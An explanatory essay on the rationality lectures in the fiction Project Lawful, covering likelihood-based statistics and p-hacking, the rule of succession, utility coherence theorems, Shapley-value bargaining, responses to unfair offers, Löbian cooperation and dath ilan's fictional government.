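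Arbital's *Bayesian view of scientific virtues* shows how one calculation can cover both insights, using the example of two cave-dwellers who drop a rock. Grek's theory gives a 95% probability to the rock falling. Thag's gives 33%, because it also allows for the rock going up or doing something else. The rock falls, which favours Grek by nearly 3 to 1, but Grek risked a larger loss. If Grek's remaining 5% was split evenly between the other two outcomes, a rising rock would have favoured Thag by about 13 to 1. After another rock falls, Thag claims that his theory had given that outcome 100%. Scientists ask for predictions in advance to prevent such after-the-fact claims.

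Yudkowsky makes a mistake when he applies the proposal to replication. The blog post *Fix Your Statistics* (2023) reproduces a tweet in which he says that a large experiment suggesting an effect size of 0.05 "has *failed* to replicate" a small one that found 0.2. He is right that the two experiments would not agree merely because both were significant. But whether they conflict depends on how wide the small experiment's likelihood function is. If its standard error was 0.1, its result is about a third as likely under a true effect of 0.05 as under one of 0.2, and the difference needs little explanation. If its standard error was 0.05, the result is only about 1/90 as likely, and something has probably gone wrong.

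Few scientists seem to have taken up the idea. Yudkowsky did not expect the scientific community to adopt it within ten years, and he has his Bayesian character admit that science has hardly tried it. A LessWrong user who looked for papers reporting results this way found tutorials and discussion but no examples.

### The rule of succession

A likelihood function alone does not predict the next flip. Keltham addresses this in "the alien maths of dath ilan", which opens by continuing the lecture on science with the Rule of Succession, according to *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*. Under the rule, after h heads in n flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (h + 1)/(n + 2). For HHHHHT that is 6/8, or 75%, below the 83% of heads seen so far.

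The rule assumes a uniform prior, meaning that every value of f from 0 to 1 is equally plausible before the first flip. To derive it, imagine that a marker ball lands at random on a line from 0 to 1, and let its position be f. Then n more balls land at random on the line, each counting as heads if it lands to the left of the marker and tails if it lands to the right. Each ball is heads with probability f, like a flip of the unknown coin. The n + 1 balls divide the line into n + 2 gaps. Because all the balls land at random, the next one is equally likely to land in any of the gaps, even though the gaps differ in length on any particular occasion. If h balls are to the left of the marker, h + 1 of the gaps are on that side, so the chance that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2).

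Calculus gives the same answer. The average of f⁵(1 − f) over all values of f is 1/42, and the average of f⁶(1 − f), the probability of the same six flips followed by another head, is 1/56. Dividing 1/56 by 1/42 gives 3/4.

A uniform prior is a poor choice when one knows something about the coin. Ordinary coins are very nearly fair, and someone whose experience of coins is worth 500 earlier heads and 500 earlier tails should answer 505/1,006, or 50.2%. A uniform prior is just as poor when the true frequency is likely to be near 0 or 1. After one sample of a pure substance melts at a certain temperature, the rule gives only a 2/3 chance that the next sample will too. With no data it gives 1/2, which would be an absurd opening price for the claim about spellsilver ore.

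"Uniform" can also mean more than one thing. A person might instead treat every value of f², the chance of two heads in a row, as equally plausible. That sounds just as ignorant, but it leads to (h + 2)/(n + 3), which for the same coin is 7/9, or about 78%, instead of 75%. The gap is small and would shrink with more flips, but the choice can matter when there is little data.

The rule also requires each flip to have the same chance of heads whatever came before. Phenomenal World (2018), in an essay on stopping rules, calls this a substantive assumption, though a well-supported one for coins. For the coin described earlier that gave one head, five tails and then 25 heads, the rule gives the next flip a 27/33, or 82%, chance of heads. Applied only to flips that followed a head, it gives 25/27, or 93%.

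### Can honest likelihoods mislead?

Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that nobody can "p-hack" likelihoods. To p-hack is to adjust an analysis, or the amount of data, until the p-value looks good. The simplest way is to check after every few flips and stop when the result is favourable. With p-values this always works eventually. An experimenter who keeps adding batches of data, each large enough to outweigh all the earlier ones combined, has about a 5% chance of reaching significance with each batch, and after 14 batches is more likely than not to have succeeded at least once.

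His Scientist proposes trying the same trick on likelihoods by flipping a fair coin up to 300 times, checking constantly, and stopping if the data ever favour a coin with 55% heads by 20 to 1. The Bayesian has already simulated this, and the false result occurred 1.4% of the time.

A general limit lies behind that figure. If a $1 stake is multiplied by the likelihood ratio after each flip, the multiplier is 0.55/0.5 = 1.1 for heads and 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 for tails. With a fair coin, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so each flip is a fair bet, and no stopping rule can make a series of fair bets profitable on average. If the experimenter stops on reaching $k, the chance of getting there times k cannot exceed the original $1, so the chance is at most 1/k. For a ratio of 20, that is 5%, however many flips the experimenter is prepared to make. The simulated figure was lower partly because each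 run ended after at most 300 flips.

Yudkowsky defends his claim with a related theorem. The average of a Bayesian's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior, so no experiment can be expected to push belief in a chosen direction. A critic on LessWrong replied that this only rules out cheating on average. Suppose every bet in a casino is fair, and a regulator approves any drug whose maker multiplies its money by ten there. A good strategy can raise a maker's chance of approval to 10%, which is the 1/k limit for k = 10, and a bad one can leave it at zero, so makers can still gain by gaming the test.

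The limit also assumes that both hypotheses were fully specified in advance. Experimenters seldom know what size of effect to expect, and the critic pointed out that they can pick the best-fitting alternative after seeing the data. The FAQ that accompanies the proposal, *likelihood not pvalue faq*, says that a likelihood function has only one degree of freedom, the choice of hypothesis class. That choice can matter a great deal. If 10,000 flips give 5,100 heads, the p-value is just under 0.05, and the data favor a coin with exactly a 51% chance of heads over a fair one by 7.4 to 1. But they favor the fair coin by about 11 to 1 over "some bias, anywhere from 0 to 1", because that hypothesis gives most of its probability to coins that would have produced very different totals.

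Another LessWrong user answered that a Bayesian always has a prior, and that a bias of exactly 51%, picked out afterwards, should get a very low one. Yudkowsky's dialogue makes the same point with an extreme case. If a coin is flipped 20 times, the hypothesis that someone rigged it to produce the exact sequence that appeared beats the fair-coin hypothesis by about a million to one. But there are about a million such sequences, so the prior for any one of them should be small enough to cancel the advantage. This is a good defence for readers who apply a prior, but someone who reads only "7.4 to 1" in an abstract could still be misled.

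### Missing results and error rates

The most damaging objection concerns omitted data. The critic gives the example of someone who flips ten coins and shows only the heads. The defender calls this lying, since a scientific paper implicitly promises to disclose everything relevant. The critic replies that by such a broad definition, p-hacking always involves lying too. The dialogue is inconsistent on this point, because Yudkowsky at one point excludes both lying and "omitting data", but excludes only outright lying when he restates the claim.

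Results can go missing without anyone being deceptive. Suppose 20 laboratories each flip a fair coin six times, and journals publish only results with five or more heads. There is a 90% chance that at least one laboratory gets such a result, and its likelihood function will be accurate. A reader who takes HHHHHT at face value sees evidence of 4.3 to 1 for a coin that lands heads 5/6 of the time. A reader who knows the journals' policy, but not how many laboratories tried, should instead compare how often each coin produces HHHHHT among published results. That is 1 in 7 for the fair coin and 1 in 11 for the biased one, which would more often have given six heads, so the evidence slightly favours the fair coin. A filter on which results reach the reader can therefore reverse which coin the evidence favours, even though an experimenter's private plan to stop at the first tail makes no difference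 to the likelihoods.

Frequentists also care about the experimenter's plan because they are judging the procedure as well as the coin. Yudkowsky's Scientist wants a test that seldom gives false alarms. Such a test is useful to a regulator who reviews hundreds of drugs, because a 5% false-positive rate means that about five in every hundred useless drugs will pass, whatever anyone believed beforehand. But the method depends on experimenters being honest about their plans, and the Scientist concedes that people shade the truth about plans more readily than about data.

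Against this, Yudkowsky's Bayesian cites a theorem that Abraham Wald proved in 1947. Roughly, if a decision rule can't be improved in some cases without doing worse in others, it is equivalent to starting with a prior and updating it by Bayes' rule. Somebody who insists on p < 0.05 under both coin plans will call the coin biased under one plan and not under the other, on identical flips, and no single prior and weighting of errors could justify both decisions. The theorem is an argument against using a fixed p-value threshold for every kind of experiment, but it doesn't rule out choosing a procedure for its error rate. The 1/k limit, which is the best guarantee that likelihood ratios have, is itself an error rate.

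The LessWrong critic concluded that the real protection comes from disclosing all the data and naming the alternative hypothesis in advance, and that p-values are fine under those conditions. That goes slightly too far, because a likelihood ratio stays within its limit however often the experimenter looks, while an ordinary p-value must be corrected for each look. But neither statistic can account for an experiment that nobody reported. Dath ilan's markets would help more with that, because traders who have bet on a named replication will want to know what happened to it.

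## Utility, bargaining and government

Anyone choosing between two risky plans has to consider how much each outcome matters as well as how likely it is. Keltham's Utility lectures explain how to represent these preferences with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. Keltham teaches that people whose choices fit no such function will sooner or later throw away something they want. He bases this on coherence theorems, which prove that anyone whose choices break certain rules can be led into an avoidable loss.

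Yudkowsky covers the same material in an essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, with an example about pizza. Suppose a diner prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, and will pay a cent to swap any pizza for one she likes better. If she starts with mushroom, she will pay a cent for pineapple, another for onion, and a third to get back to mushroom. She is then three cents poorer with the same pizza, and the cycle can repeat. No set of numbers fits her preferences, because onion's number would have to be higher than pineapple's, pineapple's higher than mushroom's, and mushroom's higher than onion's.

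The essay also applies this reasoning to lives and money. In a hypothetical case, a hospital spends $2 million on a treatment that saves one patient and turns down a $1 million programme that would save two. Funding the programme instead would save one more life and $1 million. A hospital that used the same price per life for every decision would not miss such a swap, even if its managers found the price distasteful.

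A ranking is enough to choose between outcomes that are certain, but risky choices also depend on the sizes of the utilities. A more consistent diner might have a utility of 1 for onion pizza and 0 for mushroom. If she is indifferent between a certain pineapple pizza and a gamble with a 70% chance of onion and a 30% chance of mushroom, her utility for pineapple is 0.7. She picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Doubling all the utilities or adding 10 to each would not change her choices.

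### How much do the theorems prove?

Critics argue that Keltham's claim is stronger than the theorems. The best-known result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proves that anyone whose preferences meet several conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. It does not prove that everyone else can be exploited. The pizza example supports only one of the conditions, that preferences don't run in circles. Another is completeness, which means that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

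People often lack complete preferences. Suppose Carissa cannot rank a career as a wizard against one as a priest, and adding a dollar to either does not make her prefer it. She might swap "wizard plus a dollar" for "priest", and then "priest" for "wizard", and end up a dollar worse off. She can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already given up. Keith Wynroe, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses an argument of this kind to deny that agents with incomplete preferences will notice a problem and turn themselves into expected-utility maximisers.

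Some utility function will always fit an agent's choices if the outcomes are described finely enough. The diner with circular tastes might value "mushroom, after a round of trading" above "mushroom", in which case she is paying for entertainment. Wynroe objects that this removes nearly all the theory's predictive content, since any behaviour would fit. A defender replies that the theory needs only the weak assumption that agents try not to harm themselves by their own standards. That is reasonable, but Keltham teaches much more than that. The theorems are most useful to someone who has already decided which outcomes count as the same and wants to check a plan for waste.

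They also don't settle what anyone ought to want. A person who cares only about mushrooms can be as coherent as one who wants to close Hell. Keltham leaves that question to the late lecture on wants, which, according to *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*, also covers how people should want things.

### Twelve jellychips

Two people with coherent preferences can still disagree about how to share, and their utility functions don't help much. If Bob claims that an apple is worth two units to him and only one to Alice, he may have doubled his numbers, which doesn't change his behaviour. A rule for sharing therefore needs a common measure, such as money or sweets, or some other idea of what is fair.

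In the Negotiation lecture, Keltham describes how children in dath ilan learn this. In their first game, one child proposes a division of 12 jellychips and the other accepts or refuses. If the second child refuses, both get nothing. Economists call this the Ultimatum Game. The Arbital article *Ultimatum game* compares it to the sale of a used car that is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer. Any price in between benefits both, so a buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 is in effect offering the seller $1 out of $10.

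In the next, harder game, two children must work together at separate stations to solve a puzzle, and one of them sometimes has much more to do. Somebody suggests that the children each rate their own effort from 0 to 12 and divide the chips in that ratio. According to the narration, this relies on honesty, which is less of a problem for children in dath ilan than for adults in Golarion.

Readers of the story usually take dath ilan's mature answer to be the Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. As *Fair Shares in Cooperation* explains, one imagines the participants joining the project in every possible order, and gives each person the average amount that their arrival adds. It is the only rule that meets four conditions:

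- The shares add up to the whole gain.
- Two people who would add the same amount to any group get equal shares.
- Someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Dividing two projects separately gives the same totals as dividing them together.

Suppose Aylick must work one station, and either of two other children can work the second. Any team with Aylick and at least one helper earns 12 chips, and none of the children mind the effort. Aylick adds 12 chips when she joins unless she comes first, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so her share is 8. The helpers get 2 each because either can replace the other.

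One LessWrong reader uses the Shapley value to correct the children. Aylick puts in effort worth three chips to her, and Brogue puts in effort worth one. They earn 12 chips, so the surplus after subtracting four for effort is eight. Neither could earn anything alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole eight. Each is second in half the possible orders, so each should gain four. Aylick gets 3 + 4 = 7 chips and Brogue gets 1 + 4 = 5. The children's rule would divide the chips 9 to 3, so Aylick would gain six and Brogue two.

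The Shapley division also gives the children less reason to lie. If Brogue claims to have done three chips' worth of work, both rules give him six chips. Lying gains him three chips under the children's rule, but only one under the Shapley rule. An even split gives them no reason to lie, though Aylick then gains three and Brogue five. That may be fair enough if the hard jobs rotate.

### Other ideas of fairness

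A reviewer of the story wrote that anyone who rejects a solution like the Shapley value must do something obviously dumb in some situation. Another reader objected that nobody can turn a person's notion of fairness into a money-losing cycle like the diner's, and the reviewer conceded the point. "Dumb" here meant only breaking conditions that sound like common sense. The children could say that hard work deserves a reward beyond its cost, and so reject the way the example counts effort, without contradicting any theorem.

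One alternative, the ROSE value, came out of an attempt to predict how *Project Lawful* would end. Its inventor worried about threats, because under some extensions of the Shapley value, a player who acquires a torture machine gets a larger share for not using it. The ROSE value is designed so that no one's share changes when players are given buttons that destroy one another's gains.

One odd result of this resistance, by one commenter's reckoning, is that a baker who has already baked a loaf, and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away, should get one cent for it. Throwing it away would hurt Alice and gain the baker nothing, so he can't charge for refraining. The commenter suggested that the baker telephone Alice before baking. If the ingredients cost $1 and Alice is sure she wants bread, she commits to paying $1.01. If there is only an even chance that she will want it, she can agree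 to pay $2.02 if she does. The inventor's proof that the ROSE value is the only acceptable solution covers just a simple kind of two-player game, and the inventor acknowledged that some conditional threats still worked against it.

### Answering an unfair offer

Bargainers may disagree about what is fair, so they need a way to respond to offers they consider unfair. Accepting every such offer encourages bad offers, but refusing every one is wasteful, because a disagreement over whether one person's fair share is $5 or $4.99 might leave both people with nothing.

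The older children teach a compromise. If the fair split of 12 chips is 6 to 6 and someone proposes to keep seven, the responder should accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. The proposer then expects slightly less than six chips and would have done better to offer an even split. With $10 to divide, a proposer who tries to keep $6 should succeed just under 5/6 of the time. In general, the probability of acceptance should be below the proposer's fair share divided by what the proposer tries to keep, and a little further below it as offers get worse.

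*Ultimatum game* also reports how often people in an experiment accepted various offers. Multiplying an offer's acceptance rate by the amount the proposer keeps gives the proposer's average earnings from that offer.

| Offer out of $10 | Limit on acceptance under the rule | Acceptance by real people | Proposer's average takings from real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
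| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

Real people reject low offers much more often than the rule prescribes, possibly because some other responders accept them too readily. If most people accept $3 with 70% probability, a proposer expects $4.90 from them. But if more than one person in 14 accepts it with 90% probability, offering $3 to everyone becomes more profitable than offering $5, so the others have reason to reject it more often. Participants who scored well on a test of careful reasoning were, oddly, easier to exploit with an offer of $4. They accepted it 92% of the time, so it earned proposers an average of $5.52, against $4.95 for an even split.

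Refusals under this rule waste money. After an offer of $4, the two players together receive an average of about $8.33 of the $10. Yudkowsky proposed the rule in reply to a proof by Stuart Armstrong that no bargaining rule can both avoid all waste and remove every incentive to lie about one's preferences.

The children's second round of games goes better. They sometimes roll a die and refuse an offer, but nobody takes the refusal as a punishment. A child who thinks an offer is too generous may accept it and toss a chip back. With practice, they agree more often about what is fair.

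The LessWrong post *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes trying the idea at work. Before a performance review, the writer told their boss that they would stay at the company with a probability of 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after an improvement plan. The writer got an average rating and rolled a ten-sided die, and the result was to stay. This doesn't show that the announcement improved the rating. A commenter noted that the writer ran a risk-analysis team, and warned that in most workplaces the tactic would permanently damage trust.

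### When is a refusal a threat?

Commenters also pointed out that the proposer might commit first by announcing a low offer. Defenders of the rule answer that the responder should roll the dice anyway, because if an early commitment could change the responder's policy, everyone would make one. The responder should treat a machine built to demand $9 the same way, because otherwise people would build such machines. This reasoning does not apply to a field with a poor harvest, since nobody designed the field to exploit the farmer.

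A harder objection is that refusing looks like a threat, and dath ilan teaches people not to give in to threats. Near the end of the story, the gods will bargain with Keltham only because he would rather destroy the world than leave it as it is. If he had planned to destroy it only to frighten them, they would have ignored him. By that test, turning down $4 is a threat, because $4 is better than nothing and the only reason to refuse it is to influence the proposer.

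The usual reply is that a threat aims to get more than a fair share, while the rule only stops the other side from getting more than its fair share. The distinction therefore depends on what counts as fair. In the 1950s the United States threatened massive nuclear retaliation if the Soviet Union took West Berlin. The United States would have called this deterrence, while the Soviet Union might have called it a threat, and the reviewer doubts that anyone has worked out mathematics that would settle which it was.

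The two sides don't have to agree on fairness for the rule to work. Small disagreements do little harm, but large or repeated ones can be ruinous. A silk merchant who gives each highwayman half of the remaining cargo has an eighth left after three. One reader says the merchant should burn the silk rather than give a pure extortionist even 1% of it, but should bargain with a robber who can protect the cargo for the next 20 miles. The distinction is sensible, though in practice the same robber may be both threatening the merchant and offering protection.

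### Cooperation between agents who can predict each other

In the Cooperation lectures, Keltham turns to agents whose choices depend on predictions of one another. A case with one predictor illustrates Yudkowsky's view of such choices. A selfish traveller is dying in a desert without her wallet. A driver who can tell whether she is lying offers her a lift for $10, payable at her hotel. Once there, she will have no selfish reason to pay. If she follows causal decision theory, she will consider only the effects of each act from that moment on, and so refuse to pay. The driver foresees this and leaves her. If she follows functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, she will treat her decision as the output of a procedure that the driver is also predicting. She will then pay, so the driver gives her the lift.

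The prisoner's dilemma has two such agents. In one version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other does, yet both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. If each can read the other's program, each might cooperate only after predicting that the other will. But two programs that simulate each other would run forever, because each needs the other's result before it can finish.

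Löb's theorem, the subject of the guide linked to the second Cooperation lecture, offers a solution. If a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", then by this theorem the system can prove the statement itself. Suppose each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".

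1. If S has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates.
2. Each program then cooperates, which makes S true.
3. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

A program that always defects can't exploit either program, because no sound system proves that the defector will cooperate. The result requires readable code and enough time to find the proof. People have neither, so for them it is at most a reason to become easier to predict.

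### Government as a bargain

The Governance lecture applies the same ideas to a whole society. Keltham asks the class to imagine educated people starting again on an empty plain. They invent property, an imaginary label that everyone agrees to respect, because nobody will sow a field if others can eat the crop. As a child, Keltham thought this made any series of voluntary trades fair. A teacher asked him to imagine that one woman, Elzbeth, had come to own all the land in the world. Children born afterwards would get nothing for respecting her labels, and might reasonably stop. Dath ilan therefore charges rent on unimproved land and treats everyone as owning a share of the proceeds. Young Keltham demanded his share in cash, and learned that police oversight, emergency services and other public goods used it all up.

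Voting runs through several layers so that each voter can talk to someone who matters. A voter picks a Delegate, who needs at least 50 votes and gains less from each additional vote after 200. Delegates choose Electors, who each represent 4,000 to 25,000 voters. Electors choose about a thousand Representatives, who choose nine Legislators. Voters can withdraw support at once but must wait 60 days to add a new name to their list of choices, which slows takeovers by charismatic candidates. A Delegate can never become an Elector, so nobody can win that promotion by pleasing the layer above. Giving a billion voters this personal contact would take about five million Delegates with 200 votes each.

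Every regulation needs one Legislator who has read it aloud and accepted responsibility for it. When that Legislator retires, another must do the same or the regulation lapses. Similarly, in the executive, one named person is answerable for each decision and someone else is assigned to review it. Keltham reasons that committees and elaborate rules let people avoid blame. The arrangement discourages pointless rules, but it could also discourage useful ones, since a Legislator is blamed for a rule that fails but might not be blamed for a disaster that a missing rule would have prevented.

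Dath ilan also holds an annual festival at which citizens rehearse overthrowing the government. They estimate that a real overthrow would cost about 5% of a year's output, and the rehearsals are meant to reduce that cost. As in any negotiation, the citizens' position depends on what they can get without a deal, so the less it costs to replace a government, the less mistreatment they have to accept.
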